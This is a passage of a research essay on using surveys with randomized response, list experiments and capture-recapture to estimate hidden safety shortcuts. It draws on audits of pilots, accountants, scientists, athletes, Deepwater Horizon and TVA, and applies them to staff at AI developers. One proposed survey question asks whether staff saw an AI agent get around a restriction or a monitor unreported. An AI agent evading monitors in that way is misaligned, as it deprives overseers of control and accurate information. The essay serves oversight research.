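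The sample was also skewed. To stay independent of the airlines, the unions and the FAA, the team drew names from a public register that pilots could ask to leave, then filtered them for qualifications that airline pilots often have. That left roughly 36,000 of perhaps 100,000 airline pilots, with too many captains and too many people who flew the largest aircraft. A developer's staff list would avoid this problem, but the surveyors would have to get it from the developer.

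The National Research Council recommended that nobody use the public data to calculate rates or trends, while GAO called the project a successful proof of concept whose limitations a new survey could overcome. These verdicts are compatible because the National Research Council was judging a set of data, which it saw only in redacted form, and GAO was mostly judging a method. Even a perfect sample of the same size would have been too small to measure the most dangerous events reliably. About 8,000 interviews a year could detect a 20% change for roughly half of the main safety questions, but a statistician who had worked with the team said that measuring complete engine failures would require about 40,000 pilots.

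### How NASA withheld the results

In 2003, NASA and the FAA agreed not to release any results until working groups of aviation experts had reviewed them. The groups met twice, never saw the raw data and disbanded without agreeing on anything. In January 2007, NASA handed an online version of the survey to the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, which never fully put it into use.

The Associated Press spent more than a year seeking the data under the Freedom of Information Act. NASA refused, saying that publication could damage public confidence in airlines and hurt their business. A congressional committee held hearings in October 2007, and NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, promised to release the results. NASA published raw, heavily redacted data that December, according to AIN's *NASA Releases Pilot Survey Results* (2008), and said it did not intend to analyse it.

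By then, NASA also feared that someone could identify the pilots by combining their answers with other records, which was a reasonable concern for private pilots of rare aircraft. But the redactions removed the interview dates, the aircraft models and the length of the period each pilot had been asked about, which the Union of Concerned Scientists says analysts needed to correct for double counting. GAO pointed out that other agencies let approved researchers use even more sensitive data under confidentiality agreements, with stiff penalties for breaking them. The National Research Council thought NASA should have settled these questions when it designed the survey.

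A survey of AI staff could fail in the same way. If the developer sees the results before deciding whether to publish them, it can cite respondents' privacy as a respectable reason to withhold them. Writing down beforehand which figures will be published and who may see the rest would make that excuse harder to use.

### Accountants who sign off unfinished checks

Financial auditors check companies' accounts by working through a list of steps and signing each one when it is done. In a *premature sign-off*, the auditor signs for a step without completing it. Something very similar happened to the engineer's evaluation.

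Accounting researchers have been asking about premature sign-off since the 1970s. Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues (2002), in *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe*, review 22 earlier articles on it and on a related habit, reporting fewer hours than one worked. One of these, by McNair in 1991, asked 150 junior accountants what they did to stay within the time allowed for a job:

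| Behaviour | Usual penalty | Share who admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting too few hours | None | 62.7% |
| Accepting a client's weak explanation | Counselling | 60.0% |
| Not pursuing questionable items | Counselling | 43.3% |
| Superficial review of documents | Dismissal | 35.3% |
| Premature sign-off | Dismissal | 20.7% |

Accountants are less likely to admit to shortcuts that carry heavier penalties. They may avoid the ones that could get them fired, or they may take them and keep quiet. Researchers can't tell which from direct questions, so some turned to randomized response.

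Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing asked some auditors directly about premature sign-offs and others by randomized response (abstract in the American Accounting Association's *Contents of Auditing*, 1997). Using randomized response, they estimated that over 78% had signed off an audit step prematurely at least once, and that the average auditor had done so almost ten times in a year. Auditors who were asked directly reported significantly less premature sign-off.

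Arnold and colleagues report a sample of 119 senior auditors in the United States. If half of them used randomized response, sampling alone would give the 78% estimate a margin of error of more than ten points either way, and the chance device would widen it. The low end of that range would still be a majority. But nobody compared the answers with the auditors' files, so this result also depends on the "more is better" assumption.

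Arnold and colleagues also compare the 78% with 58% in a 1991 study of 409 auditors by Raghunathan, and suggest that the problem may be getting worse. The comparison is weak because the 58% covers the auditors' whole careers and the 78% only one year, and because Reckers and colleagues had used a method meant to draw out more admissions. A developer that switched from direct to indirect questions between two annual surveys could see the same kind of increase even if its staff's behavior hadn't changed.

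### Nobody admitted it when asked directly

*Truth or Consequences* (Gibson and Frakes, 1997), another comparison from the same year, shows how badly a direct question can fail. Gibson and Frakes mailed questionnaires to 800 accountants in Washington State. Each questionnaire described two of four situations and asked whether the respondent had ever done what the accountant in the story did. Half the accountants answered directly. The others used a spinner that directed them to answer truthfully 70% of the time and to give the answer it indicated the other 30%.

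When asked directly, no accountants admitted to a premature sign-off or to auditing a bank that gave their own firm's employees cheap loans, both of which the profession's code of conduct clearly forbids. The spinner produced significantly more admissions of both, and of breaching the confidentiality of working papers. It made no significant difference to admissions of taking on work that the accountant was not qualified to do, where the code leaves more room for excuses.

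These results suggest that people lie most about clear violations. If that also holds at AI developers, direct questions would be least accurate about whether a company skipped evaluations it had publicly promised to run, and more accurate about vague worries over safety culture.

The evidence is thin, though. Only 188 accountants, about 27% of those who received the questionnaire, returned usable answers, which leaves roughly 47 for each combination of story and method. Even if about 6% of such accountants would directly admit to a premature sign-off, a group of 47 could easily include none of them. The spinner estimates are even noisier. If the spinner forced "yes" and "no" answers equally often, an estimate would have to reach roughly 15–20% to be significantly above zero. Some of the extra admissions could also have come from accountants who misread the spinner they received by post.

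Gibson and Frakes cite an earlier study, Buchman and Tracy's *Obtaining Responses to Sensitive Questions* (1982), in which randomized response increased admissions of unethical behaviour. But Larkins, Hume and Garcha found no such benefit in *The Validity Of The Randomized Response Method In Tax Ethics Research*, which compared randomized response with direct questioning among professional tax preparers. They concluded that randomized response did not reduce bias, and suggested that tax preparers may not be good subjects for it. *Estimating the incidence of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing* (1995) describes a similar comparison among students, who answered questions about cheating and about reporting other people's cheating. Randomized response made no significant difference to either estimate. Students who had not reported a classmate may have had little to fear from admitting it.

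Researchers can also ask people what they have seen rather than what they have done. *The organizational response to the discovery of false sign-off* (2011) describes a survey that asked auditors about false sign-offs they had discovered, what they did about them, and how the firm responded to the cases they reported. Earlier interviews and experiments had suggested that auditors sign off falsely partly because firms do too little to discourage it. A survey of AI staff could follow the same sequence of questions. It would record both the engineer who told nobody and the two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about poor monitoring, and could distinguish between them.

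### Scientists who make up data

The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity is a much larger example. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues published its results in 2022 in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*. About a fifth of the academics they invited took part, and 6,813 completed the survey. They used randomized response for the two most serious questions and estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data and 4.2% had falsified data in the previous three years. They asked directly about milder practices, and 51.3% of respondents said they frequently engaged in at least one.

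*How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, Fanelli's 2009 review of earlier surveys, found that on average about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, and about 14% said they knew of a colleague who had. The Dutch estimates are roughly twice the 2% figure, although they cover only three years.

Better privacy or careless answering could explain the difference. If no Dutch academic had ever fabricated anything and 9% of respondents had answered at random, a symmetric randomized response design would still have produced an estimate of about 4.5%. People who refuse to give a forced "yes" lower the estimate, so the true figure could also be higher. The sample of 6,813 keeps the margin of error to about 1.4 points but doesn't correct either problem.

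Fanelli's 14% has a different weakness. If one scientist invents data and six colleagues find out, all seven can truthfully report the same case, just as two pilots can report the same bird strike. The figure for colleagues therefore does not show that six out of seven guilty scientists lied about themselves.

The response rate was low partly because universities refused to cooperate with the survey. *Science* reported in 2020 that many Dutch universities had refused, so the researchers had to find e-mail addresses themselves and write to academics without their employers' support. An outside group surveying AI developers might face the same refusal and would find fewer addresses online.

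### Athletes who dope

The highest estimates come from elite sport. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. They used the unrelated-question design. Each athlete thought of somebody's birthday, and the date determined whether they answered a harmless question about it or a question about whether they had knowingly doped in the past year. The researchers estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in that period. About 0.5% of drug tests at the World Championships and 3.6% at the Pan-Arab Games were positive.

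These two kinds of figures measure different things. A drug test detects traces of particular substances on one day, and an athlete who doped in the winter may be clean by August, so the tests did not necessarily miss 99% of cheats. But the gap does suggest that positive tests are a poor guide to how many athletes dope, much as the incidents a developer has logged are a poor guide to how many its staff have seen.

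The results did not appear in a journal until 2017, as *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*. The researchers had argued with sports authorities for years over permission to publish. Meanwhile, the authorities could keep citing the much lower figures from drug tests.

In 2022, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues cast doubt on the estimates in *Hidden figures*. Athletes at the same events had also answered a second indirect survey, in which they reported how many of five statements were true for them. Four of the statements were harmless, each with an even chance of being true, and the fifth was about doping, so the average count should have been two plus the share who had doped. This method put doping at about 21% for the World Championships and 11% for the Pan-Arab Games, whereas *Hidden figures* had given the higher estimate for the Pan-Arab Games.

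Random answers are not enough to explain the disagreement. Nearly four-fifths of the athletes would have had to answer the birthday survey at random to turn a true 21% into 43.6%. Random answers also could not explain the 57.1% estimate, because they cannot raise a lower true figure past 50%. Either many athletes misunderstood the birthday method in a more systematic way, or many of those who had doped left doping out of their count in the other survey. Both could have happened, since the athletes came from many countries and filled in the questionnaires during a competition.

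Even the lowest of the four estimates is well above the share of positive tests, which is fairly good evidence that testing missed a lot of doping. But the estimates differ so much between methods that they are almost useless for judging whether doping was getting worse.

### Which lessons recur?

The most consistent finding is that institutions resist. NASA withheld pilots' answers, Dutch universities would not help survey their academics, and sports authorities delayed the release of athletes' answers. Each institution had a reputation to protect and some control over the survey or its results. The same would be true of an AI developer, so the terms of access and publication matter at least as much as the choice between randomized response and list experiments.

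Double counting affected the pilots' reports and probably also the scientists' reports about their colleagues. It will affect any survey that asks what people have seen, unless the survey reports only the share of staff who have seen something.

Evidence is mixed on whether indirect questions draw out more admissions, even within a single profession. Several studies of accountants found an increase, but the tax preparers showed none. Only one small postal survey supports the idea that direct questions work worst for clear violations. That is too little evidence to rely on yet, but the idea is plausible enough to test at an AI developer, for example by asking half the staff directly about a broken public commitment and the other half indirectly.

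## How precise can estimates be in a small workforce?

If 400 staff answer with the die, an auditor can usually distinguish a company where 10% of people kept quiet about a shortened evaluation from one where 30% did, but not from one where 5% did. Safety teams are too small for even the comparison between 10% and 30% to be reliable. Estimating the number of incidents, rather than the share of people who know of one, requires different questions.

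### How many people are there to ask?

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

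Their safety teams are far smaller. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough count that month (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). Mentat's summary of her column, *Safety's rounding error*, reports about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three. The count leaves "safety" undefined, so another researcher could easily get a different number.

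Staff totals are not fully comparable either. Epoch AI, a research group that collects them, counts only Google's main AI division, so its Google total may leave out support staff whom OpenAI would include. Prevalence depends on who is counted. If 50 people know of a shortcut, they are 5% of 1,000 researchers but 1% of 5,000 employees. The auditor should therefore decide who belongs in the survey before seeing any answers.

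### The margins for each method

The table gives 95% margins in percentage points. If the method's assumptions hold, about 95 of every 100 surveys would produce an estimate within that distance of the true share.

| Method | 100 people, true share 2% | 100 people, 10% | 400 people, 2% | 400 people, 10% | 2,000 people, 2% | 2,000 people, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±2.7 | ±5.9 | ±1.4 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±1.3 |
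| Hard garbling, fixed number of records | ±3.1 | ±6.6 | ±1.5 | ±3.3 | ±0.7 | ±1.5 |
| Hard garbling, each "no" separately | ±10.1 | ±11.0 | ±5.0 | ±5.5 | ±2.3 | ±2.5 |
| Die | ±11.3 | ±12.4 | ±5.6 | ±6.2 | ±2.5 | ±2.8 |
| List experiment | ±34.8 | ±35.2 | ±17.3 | ±17.5 | ±7.7 | ±7.8 |

For the die with 400 people and a true share of 2%, the working is:

1. Two-thirds of people tell the truth and a sixth give a forced "yes", so the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.667 × 2% + 16.7%, or 18%.
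2. The standard error of that share is √(0.18 × 0.82 / 400), or 1.92 points.
3. Dividing by 0.667 gives the standard error of the estimate, 2.88 points.
4. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.6 points.

All the figures assume a random sample from a much larger workforce, with every respondent following the instructions and answering truthfully. They also assume a garbling rate of 20%. For the list experiment, the count of harmless items is assumed to have a variance of 0.75 and a covariance of 0.025 with the sensitive answer, the averages that Blair and colleagues found in past studies.

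The assumption of truthful answers flatters the direct question most, since its narrow margin leaves out any bias from lying.

Garbling a fixed number of records gives nearly as precise an estimate as a direct question answered truthfully, because it leaves 320 of the 400 answers unchanged. In effect, the auditor has a direct survey of 320 people but does not know which 320 they are.

If the true share is 2%, the margin of error with the die is larger than the share itself, even with 2,000 respondents. With 100 respondents, a direct question would get two truthful "yes" answers on average, and about 13% of such surveys would get none. The usual margins of error are only rough guides when the counts are that small.

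### What remains after asking everyone

An auditor at a small developer could survey all the staff instead of a sample. If everyone answers truthfully, a direct question then has no sampling error. An indirect method still adds noise, because that noise comes from the dice or software used for randomization rather than from the choice of respondents.

For a company with exactly 400 staff and a true share of 10%, surveying everyone narrows the die method's margin of error only from 6.2 points to 5.5. Garbling a fixed number of records instead gives a margin of about 1.5 points. The list experiment's margin barely improves, because chance still decides who sees which list.

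Olson counted 373 safety staff across four companies, slightly fewer than the 400 people assumed in the table's 400-person columns. Even if all 200 safety staff at OpenAI took part, the die method would have a margin of error of 7.7 points for that company.

### Can a survey show that nobody kept quiet?

Suppose nobody at a developer kept quiet about a shortened evaluation. About a sixth of 400 respondents would still say "yes" because of the die, and after correcting for this, the estimate would be close to zero. But the estimate could also be zero by chance if the true share were as high as about 5%. At a company the size of Anthropic, 5% would be 265 people.

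Precision improves only slowly as more people respond. If all 5,300 Anthropic employees rolled a die and the estimate came out at zero, about 1.3% of them, or nearly 70 people, could still have kept quiet.

A direct question gives a much more precise estimate here if people answer it honestly. If all 400 respondents truthfully say "no", the auditor can be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.75%. But a frightened workforce would also answer "no" unanimously. If nine in ten people with something to report would lie, the limit rises to 7.5%, and the auditor can't tell from the answers how many would.

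Garbling a fixed number of records would give a limit of about 0.9%, so it is the best of these methods for showing that a problem is rare. But even that limit covers only people who admit to knowing something, and a single person out of 5,300 could know of a very serious incident.

### People who do not answer

The margins also leave out people who ignore the survey. Suppose the auditor invites all 500 staff at a developer, 400 use the die, and the estimate for those 400 is 10%. If none of the other 100 kept quiet about an evaluation, the share for all 500 is 8%. If all of them did, it is 28%. In general, with a response rate *r*,

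lowest possible share = *r* × estimate

highest possible share = *r* × estimate + (1 − *r*)

The two always differ by the share of people who did not answer, which is 20 points here. Adding the die's margin from the table widens the range to roughly 3–33%.

For the Bangladeshi garment workers, the same calculation puts the share who were sexually harassed at between 5% and 42% of everyone the researchers tried to reach, because about 63% took part and the garbled estimate among them was 7.7%. The top of that range is hard to believe, since most of the missing workers probably had outdated phone numbers rather than a reason to avoid the question. Every employee at an AI developer has a working e-mail address, so those who don't respond are more likely to have chosen not to.

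An auditor can narrow the range with an assumption, provided she states it. If the 100 who did not answer are between half and three times as likely as the others to have kept quiet, the share of all 500 who kept quiet is between 9% and 14%. Comparing people who answered at once with those who needed two reminders may give some idea of whether the assumption is reasonable, although people who never answer may differ from both.

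The auditor surveying 500 staff would learn more by getting more people to answer than by using a more precise method. Raising the response rate from 80% to 95% would narrow the bounds by 15 points. Replacing the die with a direct question that everyone answered truthfully would narrow the interval from chance alone by less than seven points. If the die discourages people from answering, an auditor who uses it to reduce lying could end up learning less than with a direct question.

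### Why results for small teams cause trouble

Managers will want results for their own teams, but precision and privacy get worse as the group shrinks. OpenAI's UK arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). If all 110 used the die, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, and for a team of 20 it would be about 25.

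With margins of error this large, rankings of teams mostly reflect chance. Suppose a developer has 20 teams of 20 people, and each person has the same 10% chance of having kept quiet about something. By chance, the highest team estimate would average about 38%.

Differences between larger groups are also hard to detect. If 10% of one half of a 400-person sample kept quiet, about 29% of the other half would have to have done so for the die method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. List experiments are even less sensitive, and Blair and colleagues calculate that one with 2,000 respondents needs a gap of more than 20 percentage points.

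Survey organisers often withhold results for groups below a minimum size, such as ten people, but this may not protect small groups if the published groups overlap. Suppose an auditor reports anonymous direct answers for an office of 110 people and also for the 107 who do not run safety evaluations. If 11 of the 110 and 8 of the 107 said "yes", anyone can subtract and learn that all three evaluators answered "yes". The auditor has to check every combination of published figures, including those from earlier years. Randomising some of the answers limits the damage, because any "yes" recorded for the three evaluators might then be due to chance.

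### What happens when the survey comes round again?

A developer might repeat the survey every quarter to see whether things are improving, but it could not reliably detect small changes. With 400 different people using the die each time, the margin of error for the change between two surveys is nearly nine percentage points, so a fall from 10% to 5% could easily be chance.

As with the die, repeating a garbled survey weakens deniability if someone can link a person's answers. Suppose 40 of 400 staff have something to report and say so in four quarterly surveys, and the system garbles a fifth of the records afresh each time. All 40 would have four "yes" records. Each of the other 360 would have only a 1 in 625 chance of that, so on average fewer than one of them would. Someone who linked the records could therefore identify everyone who had reported something, with almost no false matches.

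Garbling the same people's records every time solves this problem but can reveal an employee's real answer. Any record the system garbles would show "yes" from the start, so an employee whose record changed from "no" in spring to "yes" in autumn must have given that "yes" herself.

The auditor can avoid both problems by destroying the link between surveys, but she then cannot follow individuals. She could also split the staff into four groups and survey each group once a year. With 400 staff, that leaves 100 respondents a quarter and a margin of error of about 12 percentage points with the die method.

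Fast growth also makes trends harder to interpret. At least 82% of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024, so a fall in the share reporting a concern or incident may only mean that many newcomers have not yet seen one. Reorganisations make it harder to compare teams over time. OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*), so a "safety team" result from before the merger would have no clear equivalent afterwards.

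### From people to incidents

All of these figures describe people rather than incidents, and forty people who know of an incident may all have seen the same one. Asking each person how many incidents they have seen does not solve this problem, because forty answers of "one" could refer to a single incident or to several.

A question that counts events must also specify a period. Investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If he is right, a question about the past year would include months before more than half the staff had joined. A question about the past three months would suit such a workforce better, but it would capture only about a quarter as many events. The auditor could instead keep the one-year period and ask respondents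 roughly how many of those months they had worked there. This would give a rate per month worked, but it would also collect one more detail that could help identify respondents.

At the same level of privacy, a survey estimates counts less precisely than yes-or-no answers. Bose describes a box of cards in which some cards are marked with a number to report and the rest with an instruction to report the truth. With two possible answers, two-thirds of the cards can be truth cards while giving the same privacy as the die. With five possible answers, from zero to four, only 44% can be truth cards under Bose's formula. Suppose 90% of 400 staff know of no incidents and the others know of one to four, for a total of 68 sightings. The margin of error on that total would be about 128, so the survey would be useless.

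### Asking about colleagues

The auditor could also ask respondents about their colleagues, which gets information about far more people than the survey reaches. Social scientists call this *network scale-up*. Suppose 100 employees each know the work of 20 colleagues well, and together they report that 60 of those colleagues skipped a safety step. Dividing 60 by 2,000 gives an estimate that 3% of staff skip steps.

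This method misses skipped steps that colleagues don't know about. If half of those who skip a step hide it from their colleagues, the true share is 6%. The 2,000 observations also aren't independent, because twenty teammates may all be describing the same person, and some may be repeating gossip. Respondents also have to accuse others, which a loyal colleague may find harder than admitting something about herself. The result is still a share of people, not a number of incidents.

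### Two lists and their overlap

*Capture-recapture* estimates the number of incidents. Biologists developed it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Michigan researchers applied the same idea to workplace injuries by comparing overlapping sources.

Suppose an AI developer's hotline recorded 30 incidents last year, confidential interviews identified 40, and 12 were in both. The hotline recorded 12 of the 40 interview incidents, or 30%. If it also recorded 30% of all incidents, there were 30 / 0.3, or 100. Together the two sources contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 would be in neither. Because the overlap is only 12, chance alone makes the total uncertain, with a range of about 65 to 130.

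The sources also have to be independent, meaning that an incident in one is no more or less likely to be in the other. That is doubtful here, because an employee who has already reported an incident to the hotline may see no point in repeating it in an interview. If six of the 12 shared incidents went unmentioned in the interviews for that reason, the estimate would rise to 170.

An underestimate is more worrying. Suppose another 100 incidents were so well hidden that nobody would mention them to a hotline or an interviewer. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 100, but the true number would be 200. The missing incidents may well include the worst shortcuts.

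Somebody also has to recognise when two reports describe the same incident, which usually requires the name of the model, the evaluation and a rough date. If vague descriptions hid three of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133. Deniable answers cannot provide these details, because a "yes" in a garbled survey does not name an incident and the system may have generated it. If the auditor asked for details, only real answers would include them, so those answers would no longer be deniable. She therefore needs the deniable survey to estimate how many people are keeping quiet and a confidential channel to count the incidents.

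Neither the hotline nor the interviews can detect incidents that no person saw. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Computer logs could serve as a third source. If the hotline had recorded 12 of the 40 incidents from interviews but only 2 of another 40 that an auditor found in the logs, its capture rate for the logged incidents would be 5%. At that rate, the hotline's 30 incidents would imply a total of about 600, rather than the 100 implied by the interviews.

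## How would a safety culture audit at an AI developer use these methods?

Safety culture is how people in an organisation treat safety when it competes with other goals, such as a launch date. Auditors usually study it through surveys, interviews and documents. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*, for example, draws on six years of reviews that combined a staff survey with interviews of managers and focus groups of workers.

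Ordinary surveys found frightened staff in two well-documented cases, one in oil and one in nuclear power, but the findings came too late or led to too little change. An auditor at an AI developer would therefore have to decide who controls the results, as well as how to protect the people who answer.

### Five weeks before Deepwater Horizon

Transocean ran the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. After four fatal incidents, it commissioned a review of its safety culture, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). The reviewers surveyed and interviewed hundreds of employees onshore and on four rigs. They visited the Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March 2010, five weeks before it exploded on 20 April, killing 11 people.

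On the Deepwater Horizon, 46% of respondents thought some of their colleagues were afraid of reprisals if they reported something unsafe, and 15% said the rig sometimes had too few people to do the work safely. These figures come from *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the national commission's report on the oil spill. *From a Transocean Survey* (2010), a blog post that reproduces part of a New York Times story, describes one worker who was "petrified" of dropping anything from a height, even into a closed-off area, because it might get them fired. Others complained that drilling took priority over planned maintenance, according to *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (Urbina, 2010).

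The reviewers nevertheless rated the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". Almost everyone felt able to raise concerns that the rig's own managers could fix, but workers thought they had little influence higher up. The reviewers traced the fear of reprisals to decisions made in Houston, not on the rig. A single rating for the rig didn't show this difference between the rig and Houston. The 46% is also hard to interpret, because a few visibly frightened colleagues could lead half the crew to say that "some" people were afraid.

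The summary report is dated 2 July, ten weeks after the explosion. Even an earlier report might not have prevented it, because a survey can't reveal a danger that its respondents don't recognise. The crew judged their safety largely by how many injuries had caused someone to miss work. That number reflects how often people fall or get hit by something, but indicates very little about the risk of a blowout. The crew also thought the company's planning process was sound, but the Chemical Safety Board found that Transocean had not properly applied it to this well.

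British regulators had criticized the same company more bluntly the year before. After visiting four Transocean rigs in the North Sea, they praised the training but found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*.

### A nuclear plant that changed its survey

The Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government. Synergy, a specialist firm, surveyed the plant's staff in 2009, 2011 and 2013, and scores fell from each survey to the next. By 2013 the plant was in the bottom tenth of the industry on whether staff felt free to raise concerns. Staff wrote 1,203 comments. Of these, 82% were negative, and 25 of the comments were about retaliation or the fear of it.

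TVA's plan to fix the problems did not work. For the 2015 survey, TVA hired a firm with no record of assessing nuclear safety culture, and concluded from the results that its plants were above the industry norm. Consultants who later reviewed the case for TVA's inspector general thought the data did not support this conclusion, and could not find out why TVA had changed firms. Their review is attached to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017).

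In December 2015, someone at Watts Bar complained to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC (2016) concluded that operations staff did not feel free to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation and did not think managers were dealing with their concerns.

One manager told the inspector general's staff that a senior leader had told him to discipline a subordinate for letting staff answer an earlier survey as they had, and to give another manager a low leadership rating because he "did not manage the responses". When TVA later sent people to ask about the work environment, some technicians refused to talk. One turned his badge around so that nobody could record that he had refused.

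Outside reviewers did not solve the problem either. According to the inspector general's consultants, two consultants who investigated the plant in 2015 were told what to include and leave out (Associated Press, 2017). TVA's chief executive said he could not tell whether this was true. He also said the company had never disputed the regulator's finding and had spent a year working to fix the problem. TVA settled with the regulator in June 2017 and avoided a fine, according to a later Associated Press (2017) story.

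### Do survey scores predict accidents?

Higher safety culture scores go with fewer problems, but the link is modest. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared survey answers from 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear sites with the sites' records. The correlation between a site's overall score and its unplanned reactor shutdowns was −0.37 in the same year and −0.27 in the next, so scores accounted for about 7% of the variation between sites in the following year's shutdowns.

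Morrow and colleagues calculated 220 correlations, so about 11 would have looked significant even if scores and records were unrelated. Far more were significant, and nearly all of those were in the expected direction. But the overall score had no significant link with injuries at work in either year. The records also covered fairly frequent problems, because serious nuclear accidents are too rare to analyse this way.

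Studies of oil and gas have similar findings. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) found that worse safety climate scores among 2,188 workers on 28 offshore installations were associated with more leaks over the next 12 months. Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues analysed 49,500 Norwegian responses from 2001 to 2015 and found "some support" for the idea that such surveys predict leaks and spills.

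An earlier accident can also lower scores, so Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, compared survey results with incidents both before and after the survey. A survey can also miss problems at a single site. Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, compared a 2003 survey of the Norwegian platform Snorre Alpha with the investigations of a very serious incident there a year later, and found that the survey had given little warning.

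An AI developer should therefore not treat a good score as evidence that a model is safe. Questions about specific events are more useful, because each "yes" reports an event that someone could check.

### What AI developers are asked to do now

The AI industry has no equivalent of the nuclear industry's regular staff surveys. California's SB 53 requires a reporting channel but no staff survey. The Future of Life Institute's index grades whistleblowing policies, which set out what staff may report but don't reveal whether they report it. Under the 2025 proposal for third-party compliance reviews, outsiders would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and staff could help them find out.

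The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives examples of a healthy risk culture. One is a company where anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about serious risks and know how to do so.

Asking employees whether they would report a safety problem is a reasonable start, but it measures willingness, which is easy to overstate. In TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Nuclear Oversight Work Environment*, every employee of TVA's nuclear oversight group told reviewers that they would report a safety problem, yet some also feared retaliation for doing so. A survey at an AI developer should instead ask what people saw.

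### Who commissions the survey and holds the answers

The board, a regulator or an outside verifier should commission the survey, and a university or survey institute with no other business with the developer should run it. The contract should cover at least three annual rounds, so that the developer can't switch survey firms after a bad result, as TVA did. It should also specify which figures will be published and when. It should forbid managers from using the results in performance reviews, because that would give team leads a reason to "manage the responses".

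The company's legal department should not be the auditor's client. TVA claimed that lawyer-client confidentiality covered parts of the consultants' review, and the inspector general published the review with passages blacked out.

The developer should never hold individual answers. Blanchard and Gabasova (2018), in *Vision*, describe a survey system they designed for a French university that keeps very little data. Each respondent gets a simple single-use access code, such as two common words, which colleagues may swap with each other. The server stores each question's answers separately and in random order, so nobody can reassemble one person's questionnaire. Nobody sees any results until the survey closes, because someone who checked the totals after each response could work out what each respondent had said.

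Blanchard and Gabasova assume that the most likely snoop is a manager or personnel officer with limited technical skill. An AI developer employs some of the world's best security engineers, so the server has to be outside the company and its administrators need to expect a capable attacker. Swappable codes would also let an employee collect codes from uninterested colleagues and answer several times.

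Cryptography could remove the need to trust a single institution. In *Secure computation of surveys*, Feigenbaum, Pinkas and colleagues (2004) built a system in which several parties jointly calculate the results without any of them seeing the answers. They point out that hiding the answers makes it harder to check whether they are sensible. This matters less for yes-or-no questions than for the salary figures they worked with, but the system would be harder to explain to staff.

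### Whom to ask

The auditor should invite everyone who builds, tests, secures or approves models to take the survey, including contractors. BP's contractor Transocean employed the largest group of workers on the Deepwater Horizon and nine of the 11 people who died. A survey of BP's own staff would have missed them. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) covers contractors and subcontractors, and Morrow and colleagues asked each nuclear site for a staff list that included long-term contractors.

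The developer has to supply the list, so the auditor should check it, for example against the number of people with access to the systems that run evaluations. The auditor should leave out anyone who joined after the period in question began.

### What to ask

The questionnaire could open with: "These questions cover 1 September to 30 November. Count only what you saw yourself or read in a record at the time, not what you heard about later." It would then ask for a "yes" or "no" to each of these:

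1. Did you see a planned safety test stop early or not happen, when as far as you know nobody told the people who approve releases?
2. Did you see someone mark a safety test or check as complete when it was not, and leave the record uncorrected?
3. Did you see an AI agent get around a restriction or a monitor, when as far as you know nobody told the safety or security team?
4. Did you report a safety problem and wait more than two weeks without hearing what would happen?
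5. Did anyone at work discourage you from writing down or reporting a safety problem?
6. Did you see a safety test stop because of a fire in the building?

The engineer whose tests stopped after eight days would answer "yes" to the first two questions. Neither requires respondents to say who was responsible, for the same reason that NASA asked pilots about aircraft they had crewed. The fourth question would cover cases like that of the two OpenAI employees whose e-mails to executives led to no new security protocols. A three-month period suits companies with many recent hires and is short enough for most people to remember a cancelled test.

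The questions avoid the word "incident", which people define differently. They still need adapting to each company, because "safety test" may mean different things to a security engineer and someone who trains models.

The last question is a placebo. The auditor first confirms from building records that no such fire happened, so any "yes" is a mistake. If 4% of respondents report the fire, an estimate of 5% for the first question means very little. The placebo will not detect deliberate exaggeration, since an employee who wants the company to slow down gains nothing by inventing a fire.

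### Direct and garbled versions

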